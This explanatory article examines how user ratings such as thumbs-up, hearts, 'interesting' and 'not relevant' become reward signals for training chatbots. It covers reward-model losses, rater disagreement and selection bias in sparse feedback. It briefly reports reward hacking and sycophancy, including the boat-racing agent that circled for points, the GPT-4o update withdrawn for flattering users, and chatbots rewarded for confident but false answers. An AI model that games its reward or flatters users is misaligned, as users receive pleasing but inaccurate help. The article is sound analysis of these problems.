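# Do ratings such as "interesting" or "not relevant" tell a language model what users want?

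## How does a user's rating become a training reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgements of its answers. Before this, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but the text it produces after a question may not be a useful answer, and nobody can write down a formula for usefulness. Developers therefore collect ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model until its answers get high predicted ratings.

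Ratings may come from paid annotators, who judge answers by written guidelines, or from users, who press a thumb, a heart or a label such as "interesting" or "not relevant" in passing. Turning these reactions into a training signal is fairly routine engineering. It is much less clear that the signal tracks what users want, partly because "want" can mean several things.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes a system for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that used 23 features of the dialogue and a candidate reply to estimate the score a user would give. Its developers fitted the estimate to 4,340 dialogues that users had scored. They acknowledged that leaving out unscored dialogues was a significant source of bias. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators instead picked the best of four texts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended this method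 to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Their annotators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ratings evidently carry a good deal of information about what people like in an answer.

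### One press of a button

Suppose a user has missed a train and asks a chatbot whether they can get a refund on the ticket. The chatbot replies in a friendly tone that the ticket is refundable for 28 days and lists the steps for claiming the refund. The user presses the thumbs-up button.

When a user rates an answer positively, the company records the conversation, the answer and a 1. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on heart emoji. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, defines such a signal as a function that assigns 0 or 1 to a response in its context. In their data, an answer without a heart counted as a 0, whether the user disliked it or never thought of the button. The 0s and 1s also don't include the user's reason for sending a heart, which could be relief, politeness or having carefully checked a fact.

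Developers then use the stored exchanges to train a reward model. They usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which produces words, with a small layer that outputs a single number. They adjust the model's parameters until that number fits the labels. The reward model can then score answers that no person has seen. Developers need this because training requires far more scored answers than people would rate. The last stage of InstructGPT's training used 31,000 prompts (the text users send) and no human labels.

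The chatbot is the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here an action is a whole answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. If users have given a thumbs-up to confident, cheerful answers to refund questions, the reward model scores similar answers highly and the policy shifts towards them. The users who gave those ratings take no part in this stage, and nobody checks whether they got their refunds.

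Companies seldom train on one reward. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with its published rules of behaviour alongside whether users like the answer. In an April 2025 update to its model GPT-4o, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users. Training has also become more complex since InstructGPT. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of training, and in fields such as mathematics an automatic check of the answer can supply the reward. Such a check is rarely possible for everyday questions, such as one about a missed train. The published recipe for DeepSeek's R1, a model built for reasoning, still ends with a stage that combines automatic checks with reward models fitted to preferences.

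### Where the ratings come from

An annotator can label an answer on specific attributes. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who rated the overall quality of answers from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes/no questions, such as whether the answer failed to follow the instruction, made something up or gave harmful advice. An annotator with the fare rules open could mark the 28-day claim as made up. This works only for attributes that a rater can judge. The team dropped an earlier label, "potentially harmful", because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

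Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on comparisons. Annotators ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models came fairly close to that rate, predicting the choices of annotators outside their training data about 70% of the time. However, the preferred answer only has to beat the alternatives, and Lambert points out that every answer on offer may be wrong. Rankings also depend on the guidelines annotators receive. The InstructGPT team prioritized helpfulness when collecting training data, then told annotators to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The annotators also had not written most of the prompts, so they could misread what a user had meant.

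When users rate an answer with a button or emoji, nobody has to guess what the question was for, because users know why they asked. Han and colleagues favor user feedback largely because annotators who follow a researcher's guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users. Users can also provide comparisons, since some products show them two answers and ask them to choose one. But users usually lack a guideline, time and the relevant facts. A label such as "not relevant" names a quality, as an annotator's attribute does, but each user decides alone what the label covers.

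Developers can also infer users' opinions from their behaviour. Han and colleagues mention whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) computed rewards from users' laughter and the sentiment of their replies, and found that both correlated with upvotes and downvotes. Thumbs, hearts, labels and such behaviour are all user signals.

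Many behavioural signals, such as messages sent, session length and return visits, measure engagement, meaning how much people use a product. These signals don't require users to rate anything, but they are hard to interpret. A user who sends three more messages about the refund may find the chatbot helpful, or may still be trying to get a usable answer.

### The formulas

Comparisons and yes/no labels call for different calculations. For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

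$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ the answer the rater rejected. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The reward model's score for an answer is $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the following loss small on average over all the recorded comparisons:

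$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss uses the natural logarithm. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the model assigns a probability of 0.73 to the recorded choice, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes them towards the right order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Comparisons alone therefore can't establish that an answer was good enough.

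For a thumb or a heart there is no second answer. The reward model predicts the probability of a positive label, $p_\theta(x,y) = \sigma(r_\theta(x,y))$, and the loss is the binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta) = -\big[\,s \log p_\theta(x,y) + (1-s)\log\big(1-p_\theta(x,y)\big)\big]$$

The symbol $s$ is the stored label, 1 or 0; the other symbols keep their meanings. A prediction of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the user pressed the button and 1.61 if not. Over many similar exchanges, the loss is smallest when the prediction equals the share that got a positive label. The prediction therefore estimates how often people press the button, whatever their reasons.

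Users sometimes rate an answer for reasons that have little to do with the answer itself. When a user compares two answers to the same question, any bad news the question involves affects both equally. But single ratings set a correct reply to one user ("this fare is not refundable") against a pleasant reply to someone else. Han and colleagues describe this as a credit assignment problem, because the label may reflect the user's own messages or earlier parts of the conversation.

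To test how much accuracy a reward model loses without paired comparisons, researchers took a public set of annotators' comparisons, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model fitted to these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred of two answers than one fitted to full pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the gap shrank as the data grew. This is good evidence that the yes/no format does little damage, but weaker evidence about real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the labels still came from annotators who had seen both answers.

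Once the reward model is ready, the policy trains on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ gives the probabilities it assigns to all possible answers to prompt $x$. $D$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the policy's answers to them. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that model's. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers $y$, and it is zero when the probabilities haven't changed. The developers set $\beta$, which controls how heavily this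 change is penalized.

Suppose the chatbot has two possible replies to the refund question, a cautious one with a predicted thumbs-up rate of 0.6 and a cheerful one with 0.9, and starts by giving each half the time. If the predicted rate is the reward, the best policy under the objective gives the cheerful reply 73% of the time with $\beta = 0.3$ and 95% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, where the penalty is weaker. The penalty guards against over-optimisation, in which the predicted rating keeps rising while the answers get worse, but only by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point. Whether a reply is true affects the result only through its effect on the ratings.

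### What the reward stands in for

This kind of reward is a proxy, something developers measure because they cannot directly measure what they want. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) observe that engineers commonly treat a rising reward as a sign that the model is improving, although the reward model, the policy (the model being trained) and the tests of the finished chatbot are separate, and improvement on one does not guarantee improvement on the others.

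When a reward doesn't match the quality it was meant to measure, the result may be reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high reward without that quality. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It scored well by circling endlessly and never finished the race. Chatbots might similarly learn sycophancy, telling users what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. For example, a user with a weak claim to a refund may well enjoy reading that the claim is strong.

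To say that a proxy has failed, one needs some idea of what it was a proxy for. Gabriel distinguishes what a person's behaviour reveals that they prefer, what they would prefer if they were rational and informed, and what is objectively good for them. For a chatbot's answers, these correspond roughly to three senses of "what users want". The first is the user's reaction while reading, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down records. The second is how the user would judge the answer after checking it and seeing its consequences. If the railway rejects the claim because that fare was never refundable, a user who sincerely gave the answer a thumbs-up would now judge it bad. The third is the user's longer-term interest, which includes money and time, and also whether a habit of asking the chatbot leaves them better or worse at handling such matters. This interest can differ even from the user's considered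 judgement because, as Gabriel notes, people can be well informed, reason soundly and still pursue ends that harm them.

There are still decent reasons to rely on the user's reaction. Reactions are plentiful and come from the person concerned, and correcting them requires somebody else to decide what that person would think on reflection. Gabriel accepts that reactions are plentiful and treats the need for someone else's judgement as a real drawback. But he also lists ways in which behaviour misleads: people choose things without knowing the effects, they have addictions, and those with few opportunities learn to want less. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has emptied a bowl of crisps. A host who concludes that the guest would like a refill may be right, or may be making matters worse for someone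 who hoped the bowl would go away. The same inference would be fine if the bowl had held salad. A platform that optimises engagement has the same problem as the host, and according to the paper, good intentions do not solve it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of those things but are not themselves the goal of alignment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same point about clicks, which need not benefit the person who clicks or reflect that person's values. Neither argument shows how good the evidence is in a given case.

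A user's immediate reaction to an answer is a better guide to their considered judgement and longer-term interest for some requests than for others. Someone who asks for a shorter version of an email can see at once whether it is shorter and still makes sense. An answer about a refund is harder to judge on reading, because its quality depends on a rule the user has not read and a decision that arrives days later. Even if thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings agreed well with later judgements of a chatbot's current answers, training on those ratings would change the answers, and the agreement might not hold for the new ones.

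## What do raters mean by "interesting" or "not relevant"?

"Interesting" and "not relevant" concern different qualities. An answer is relevant if it bears on the user's request and interesting if it holds the user's attention, and it can be either without the other. A developer who stores "interesting" as +1 and "not relevant" as −1, to get one number from users' labels, treats the two as if they were opposite ends of one scale. The table lists four possible chatbot replies to the user who missed a train and asked about a refund.

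| | Interesting | Dull |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Your fare isn't refundable, but you can use it on the next train because your connecting train was late. | Refund claims go through a form on the train company's website. |
| Not relevant | Before the railways came, many British towns kept their own local time. | The station car park has 214 spaces. |

Suppose a stored score starts at 0, and pressing "interesting" adds 1 while pressing "not relevant" subtracts 1. The sentence about the refund form is useful but unremarkable, so it probably gets neither label and scores 0. The remark about local time could get both labels, which would also give it a score of 0. A reward model fitted to these scores learns to rate the help the user needed no higher than an interesting digression.

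If the product accepts only one label per answer, the result can be worse. Suppose 60% of users press "interesting" on the local-time remark and 40% press "not relevant". The remark's average score is 0.2, higher than the refund form's 0, so training would shift the chatbot towards trivia. This happens partly because neither label fits a plain, useful answer, so users can't report that an answer was relevant but dull.

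Storing separate numbers for "interesting" and "not relevant" keeps the four combinations of these labels distinct. The developer then has to decide how much interest makes up for a loss of relevance, and developers of a quiz app and a railway help desk might reasonably decide differently. Subtracting one label from the other also sets how much each counts, but without anybody having thought about it.

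### Four complaints under one label

"Not relevant" alone can mean several things. Suppose a chatbot explains how to claim compensation for a delayed train. One user presses "not relevant" because the train was on time and the user was late, so the answer is off topic. Another has already read the compensation rules. A third missed a funeral because of the delay and may not want to hear about money, even if the advice is accurate. A fourth is still on the platform and needs the time of the next train now, but may want the compensation rules tomorrow.

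These users need the chatbot to read the question better, remember what they already know, show some tact, or give the same information later, but the stored label is the same in all four cases. A reward model may be able to infer the reason if the user mentioned the funeral or the platform in the conversation, but often the user won't have.

Written guidelines can narrow the meaning of a rating. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked annotators whether an answer went off topic or included information unrelated to the request. This covers the user whose train was on time, but arguably none of the other users. An annotator who reads the exchange afterwards can't easily tell what the user already knew or whether the answer came at a bad time.

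An Amazon team dealt with several of these complaints separately when it added trivia to a voice assistant that guides people through recipes. In *Leveraging Interesting Facts to Enhance User Engagement with Conversational Interfaces*, Vedula, Castellucci and colleagues (2024) asked expert annotators to label each fact for relevance, novelty, informativeness, conciseness and specificity, and then for overall interestingness. A fact counted as novel if it might surprise an average user. People are less likely to already know such a fact, but a particular cook still might. To control timing, the assistant waited a set number of turns after each fact before offering another. While people were cooking, it also asked whether they wanted to hear a fact.

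Among relevant facts, the annotators most often picked novelty as what made a fact interesting. GPT-4, given the same scheme, most often picked informativeness, and it agreed with the annotators least on novelty. The team also trained a classifier to predict relevance and interestingness as two separate outputs. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, was 0.83 for relevance and 0.80 for interestingness. Classifiers trained on only one of the labels scored 0.76 and 0.67, respectively. Each label evidently carries some information about the other, which is a reason to collect both but not to merge them.

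Vedula and colleagues then ran a six-week A/B test, randomly assigning thousands of users in the United States to different versions of the assistant. Those who heard the facts rated the conversation higher on a scale from 1 to 5. They also talked to the assistant for longer, completed more of their recipes, and were more likely to come back. The longer conversations are weak evidence of interest, since asking permission adds two turns. The finished recipes are better evidence, because finishing was the users' goal. However, the team had selected facts that were both relevant and interesting, and the other group heard none. The trial therefore supports offering interesting facts that fit the task, but it can't show how users would respond to interesting facts that are irrelevant.

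### How Google defined "interesting"

Google had used an "interesting" label two years earlier, in a family of dialogue models that *LaMDA* (2022) describes. The developers of an earlier chatbot, Meena, had rated its replies for whether they made sense and whether they were specific to the conversation. They included the second question because vague, cautious replies can score well on the first. A trivial program that replies "I don't know" to every question and "Ok" to every statement scores 70% on making sense. Google's team added a third question, whether the reply was interesting, because a reply can be sensible and specific but still feeble, such as telling someone who asks how to throw a ball to pick it up and throw it.

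The crowdworkers who rated LaMDA's replies worked from these definitions:

- A reply is sensible if it is completely reasonable in context. Anything confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong fails.
- It is specific if it relates closely to what the other speaker said. "That's nice" fails as a reply to "I love tennis", because it would fit dozens of conversations.
- It is interesting if it would probably catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it is insightful, unexpected or witty.

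Raters who were unsure had to withhold the label. Crowdworkers using the third definition were also predicting what would catch "someone's" attention, whereas a user who clicks an "interesting" button is reporting what caught their own.

Raters answered the questions in a fixed order. If a rater didn't find a reply sensible, Google counted it as neither specific nor interesting without asking, and a reply rated as not specific also counted as not interesting. Five people rated each reply, and a label needed three votes. Under these rules, the remark about local time would most likely count as not interesting when given as an answer to a question about refunds. This avoids rewarding diversions, but the data contain no record of replies that people found irrelevant and still enjoyed.

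The trained model predicted the labels for its own candidate replies. It discarded candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by this score:

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Each $P$ is the predicted probability that a reply would earn the label. The user saw the reply with the highest total. Suppose a plain reply has probabilities of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.1, and a livelier one has 0.75, 0.9 and 0.8. The plain reply scores 3.55 and the livelier one 3.95, so the user sees the livelier one even though it is less likely to make sense. If the livelier reply's probability of making sense dropped to 0.6, it would score 3.5 and the user would see the plain one. Google chose the weight of 3 on making sense because it worked well across the measures. The trade-off between sense and interest was at least explicit, and a developer could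 change it without collecting new ratings.

Google used the ratings to choose among replies the model had already written. It did not use reinforcement learning, which would have adjusted the model's parameters to make higher-scoring replies more likely. The ratings did affect training in another way. Google scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the model's original training text, kept the 800,000 that passed its filters for being safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and trained the model further on those.

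Results for the largest version, with 137 billion parameters, varied considerably by attribute. In the table, "grounded" is the share of replies with claims about the world that a known source supported.

| Share of replies rated | Before fine-tuning | LaMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 25.7% |
| Safe | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Grounded | 57.9% | 73.2% |

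Specificity rose most, while only about a quarter of replies counted as interesting even at the end. Fine-tuning on ratings raised interestingness more than size did, with a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter version reaching 23.4% compared with 15.8% for the largest model without fine-tuning. LaMDA's replies even scored higher on interestingness than those crowdworkers wrote themselves. But *LaMDA* calls this a weak comparison, since the workers had little training and no financial incentive to write interesting replies.

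An interesting reply can also be false. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the model's first draft included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. But Gascoigne didn't have a solo exhibition until the early 1970s, when Miró's active years were over. A reader who didn't know the dates might well have pressed "interesting". The full system looked the claim up and found no support for it. The final reply was instead that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture, which is also interesting and came with a source. Google's raters for interestingness were told to use common sense about errors, and a separate group checked factual claims with a search tool, but a user with an "interesting" button usually does neither with much care.

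### How far raters agree

If people broadly agreed on what is interesting, a developer could treat the label as a property of the answer. Tan, Parvatham and colleagues (2025) tested this in *IntrEx*, using chat transcripts of one-to-one English lessons. They recruited more than 100 people who had learned English as a second language and asked them to imagine being the teacher or the student. The raters scored each of the other party's messages from 0 to 4 for how much it caught their attention or sparked curiosity. They also predicted how interesting the next message would be. Three people rated each part of the data.

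Early agreement among raters was low, so the team showed them each message beside a deliberately boring rewrite for comparison. In a second round, raters scored whole segments of a lesson, such as a homework review, rather than single messages. The team measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, which counts close ratings as partial agreement, corrects for chance agreement, and equals 1 when agreement is complete. Agreement on interestingness was 0.40 for single messages and 0.58 for segments.

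Judging longer stretches probably makes the task easier, because interest often builds over several messages and raters of single messages got tired. But the second round changed other things too. Raters scored only the teacher's side, and each member of a group of three earned a £3 bonus if the group's agreement reached 0.5. Such a bonus encourages people to guess what the others will answer, so some of the extra agreement may reflect a shared idea of what a typical person finds interesting rather than each rater's own reaction.

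Tan and colleagues also tested how well language models predict the average human score for a message. Random numbers centred on the middle of the scale reached an AC2 of 0.35, probably because human scores also clustered there. GPT-4o, a large general-purpose model from 2024, reached 0.47. Two much smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, reached 0.51 after training on the segment ratings. Models can therefore learn a pattern from the ratings, but they improve only modestly on random guessing. The average is also easier to predict than a single rater's reaction, because averaging three scores removes some of the differences between individuals.

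The features that correlated with high scores suggest what raters responded to. Longer messages scored higher up to a point, after which scores fell. Ratings were also higher when the rater and the student in the lesson had the same level of English, so the same message can interest one learner more than another. At the segment level, turns closer in meaning to the previous turn scored slightly lower, but teachers who reused more of a student's words scored higher. These are only small correlations, but they fit the idea that people like a reply to pick up on what they said and then add something new, which a chatbot would not achieve by maximising relevance alone.

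*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of how disagreement affects a reward model. It describes how Meta developed AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators independently judged which of two replies from a user conversation was more engaging. The team then trained reward models on three versions of these labels: only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, every label including the contradictory ones, and one randomly chosen label per pair.

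Training produced clear gains on pairs where all three annotators agreed, but little apparent gain when the models were tested against a single randomly chosen label per pair. On the pairs with full agreement, a pointwise model, which scores each reply separately, rose from 66.8% accuracy to about 71% with training. A pairwise model, which reads both replies together, rose from 67.1% to between 72.1% and 72.9%. Against the single label, the pointwise model scored 59.0% untrained and 58.9% to 60.2% trained, while the pairwise model went from 59.1% to between 60.6% and 61.5%.

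Single labels hide the improvement because annotators disagree. If two annotators prefer the first reply and one prefers the second, a model that always picks the majority's choice will match a randomly drawn label only two times in three. More training cannot raise that rate. A developer who tests a reward model on one user reaction per answer may therefore see little progress even when the model has improved.

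Training only on labels that annotators agreed on made surprisingly little difference. On the unanimous pairs, the pointwise model scored 70.9% after training only on pairs with full agreement and 70.6% after training on all pairs. This is encouraging for user ratings, because a reply rarely gets several ratings that can be checked for agreement. Over many examples, contradictory labels partly cancel out, leaving the preferences that annotators share. But Nie and colleagues warn that answers requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. Unanimous pairs are also likely to be the easy ones, and agreement that a reply is more engaging doesn't establish that it is more accurate. Averaging over many people removes real differences in taste as well as careless clicks, so the model learns what most people find engaging, which may not suit the user it is talking to.

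### What one overall score leaves out

A thumbs-up is an overall verdict, and so is the 1-to-5 rating that many annotators give. Hosking and colleagues investigated which faults such a verdict takes into account. One group of crowdworkers marked answers for ten kinds of error:

- harmful content, poor grammar or spelling, repetition, bad formatting;
- refusing a reasonable request, or acting as though the chatbot were a person;
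- going off topic;
- stating something false, misrepresenting the request, or contradicting itself.

A different group gave the same answers an overall score, using whatever criteria they thought important. The answers were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest.

The researchers then fitted a regression that estimates how much each error lowers the overall score. Six of the ten errors had an effect. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less. The four errors with no measurable effect were also the rarest, at under 1% of answers, so we can't conclude that raters would overlook harmful content if they saw more of it. The small effect of factual errors is harder to dismiss. It is probably small because checking a fact takes time, whereas anyone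 can spot a refusal at a glance. Consistent with this, annotators agreed more about refusals than about factual errors, with scores of 0.94 and 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a version of the measure for yes/no labels.

Separate labels help with this, but people don't keep them fully separate. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these answers as less relevant. They also marked them as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, although neither depends on the prompt and the instructions said to judge facts in absolute terms. The researchers suspect that annotators form a quick impression of an answer and let it influence all their ratings. If users do the same, they may also mark an answer that misses the point as inaccurate, and a developer who takes the labels literally would try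 to fix the wrong fault.

Tone had a similar influence. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples of each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in authoritative answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in the models' ordinary answers, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

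The researchers acknowledge that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased, but the pattern is consistent with the overall scores. Assertiveness and perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation doesn't show whether confidence makes answers seem good or good answers seem confident. However, judgements of relevance barely changed with tone once the researchers excluded refusals. So a user's "not relevant", at least when it means "off topic", may be more trustworthy than the same user's opinion of whether the answer is true.

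These results come from text that models wrote to instructions, and the evidence here about training models on such scores is only preliminary. At the same level of perceived quality, Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which learned from preference scores by a different method. The two models also differ in other ways, so the training method may not be the cause. The comparison does show that a model can get good ratings without sounding as assertive as Llama 2.

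In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) built a reward by hand from simple features, trained a language model on it, and checked whether the model's score from an established reward model also rose, a method they call reverse reward engineering. The score rose when the hand-built reward favoured relevant and reasonably long answers to open-ended questions and consistent answers to questions with a definite answer. This suggests that a few visible qualities account for much of what a reward model measures, although two rewards can rise together without measuring the same thing. Relevance and detail are part of what users want, but a false answer can have both. The false claim that the missed train's ticket was refundable for 28 days was on topic and came with a full list of steps.

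## Which answers get rated, by whom, and for what?

Most answers never get a rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports on 372 people who used Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, over nine weeks. They took about 36,000 conversational turns and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. On Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues counted only about one heart per thousand messages.

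Users choose when to rate an answer, and that choice depends partly on how they feel about it. This creates selection bias. If the rated answers were a random sample, a small share of all answers would be enough, just as pollsters can describe a whole country from a thousand interviews. It is also impossible to tell from the log whether a click concerns the last answer, an earlier one, the topic or just the user's mood.

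### How a worse answer can score higher

In this invented example, 10,000 people read answer A to the refund question and another 10,000 read answer B. Answer A explains the rule clearly and satisfies 70% of its readers. Answer B is vaguer but ends with a warm farewell, and it satisfies 60%. Dissatisfied readers press thumbs-down 4% of the time in both groups. Satisfied readers press thumbs-up 1% of the time after A and 3% of the time after B, because the farewell prompts more of them to rate the answer.

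| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied readers | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| Thumbs up | 70 | 180 |
| Dissatisfied readers | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Thumbs down | 120 | 160 |
| Thumbs up as a share of clicks | 37% | 53% |

A developer who goes by the last row would choose B, although fewer people were satisfied with it. Every click was sincere, and more data wouldn't help, since a million readers would give the same percentages. Counting every answer without a click as a 0, as Meta did with hearts, doesn't help either, because B then gets a positive label 1.8% of the time and A only 0.7%.

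The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down mixes two things:

$$\frac{\text{thumbs up}}{\text{thumbs down}} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{r_+}{r_-}$$

Here $q$ is the share of satisfied readers, $r_+$ is the rate at which they click, and $r_-$ is the rate for dissatisfied readers. The ratio is 0.58 for A and 1.13 for B. If $r_+/r_-$ were the same for every answer, approval figures would be wrong but would still put the answers in the right order. The order can change because satisfied readers click more readily for some answers than for others.

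A developer can't tell from the clicks alone which part of the formula is responsible, because the two counts depend on three unknowns, which are the share of readers who were satisfied, the rate at which they clicked, and the rate at which the others clicked. Answer A's 70 thumbs up and 120 thumbs down would also fit a case in which only 20% of readers were satisfied, with 3.5% of those clicking and 1.5% of the rest.

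In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated this problem with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored language models' answers. They counted answers that scored at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory, which was 62.5% of them. They then hid the scores and generated clicks, making dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to click as satisfied ones. Only 26% of the clicks were positive. Weighting each topic by its share of all conversations raised the estimate to 36%, because dissatisfied users also clicked more within each topic.

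The researchers got a better estimate only by giving their statistical model outside information. With rough values for how often satisfied users click and how much more likely dissatisfied users are to click, the model estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. They argue that any company can get these values from its own feedback data. This seems doubtful, because Answer A's log contains 120 thumbs down and 70 thumbs up, but nobody can tell from it that dissatisfied readers were four times as likely to click without knowing how many readers were dissatisfied. The simulation also favored the correction, since the 7% click rate assumed for satisfied users was the midpoint of the range the researchers had used to generate the clicks. When they made both groups equally likely to click, the corrected estimate was 12.5 points from the true figure, while the raw average was only 2.5 points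 from it.

### What silence means

Some signals, such as copying or sharing an answer, have no negative version. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that people often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a line of friendly conversation, however much they enjoyed it. In their model, a user copies an answer when they both like it and are inclined to act on it; otherwise, the log has no entry.

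Wang and colleagues compared ways of training a reward model on such data, again with simulated reactions. On UltraFeedback, a model that treated every missing reaction as dislike explained 15% of the variation in the true labels. Their own method, which also estimates how readily each answer draws a reaction, explained 52%. The gap was about 65 percentage points when one satisfied user in ten reacted and about 10 points when nine in ten did. Treating silence as dislike is therefore most misleading when reactions are rare, as thumbs and hearts are. Their method is guaranteed to work only if it correctly estimates how readily each answer draws a reaction, which is hard to verify when the log doesn't distinguish users who disliked an answer from those who liked it but didn't react.

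In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed about 227,000 conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public website in 2022. About 31% of users left at least one rating, but only about 2% of the chatbot's messages got a thumbs-up and a similar share got a thumbs-down. Users who pressed thumbs-down could pick a reason. The researchers had three crowdworkers judge a sample of messages from each group, independently of the user's rating.

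| User's reaction to the message | Share that crowdworkers rated good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% |
| No rating | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down: other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 38.4% |

Crowdworkers approved of most messages that users had left unrated, so treating unrated messages as failures would mislabel many good answers. The unrated messages they approved of outnumbered the messages with a thumbs-up by over 40 to 1. Complaints were more informative than praise. A thumbs-up not quite doubled the odds that crowdworkers would approve of a message, while a rating of "off topic" cut those odds by a factor of more than seven.

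This is decent support for a "not relevant" button, but crowdworkers approved of more than a third of the messages that users had called off topic. Some users may have pressed the wrong option or been joking. Others may have known something about their request that the crowdworkers couldn't see, in which case the user was right. A majority vote among crowdworkers can't distinguish these cases.

People who rate often will also shape a reward model more than those who rate occasionally, if the model gives every click equal weight. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a survey of 526 people about the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Among those who said how often they had used the buttons, 35% chose "sometimes", 23% chose most of the times they had used ChatGPT, and 6% chose every time. These figures are self-reported, and people who answer surveys are probably keener than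 average on giving feedback.

### What the click was about

Suppose a chatbot gives a user the wrong refund deadline, corrects it, and then wishes the user a pleasant journey. The user presses thumbs-up on the last message. The user may be grateful for the correction, but the log records the thumbs-up as a rating of the farewell. A reward model trained on many such ratings may score farewells higher. It may also score accurate bad news lower if users blame the chatbot for the news and press thumbs-down.

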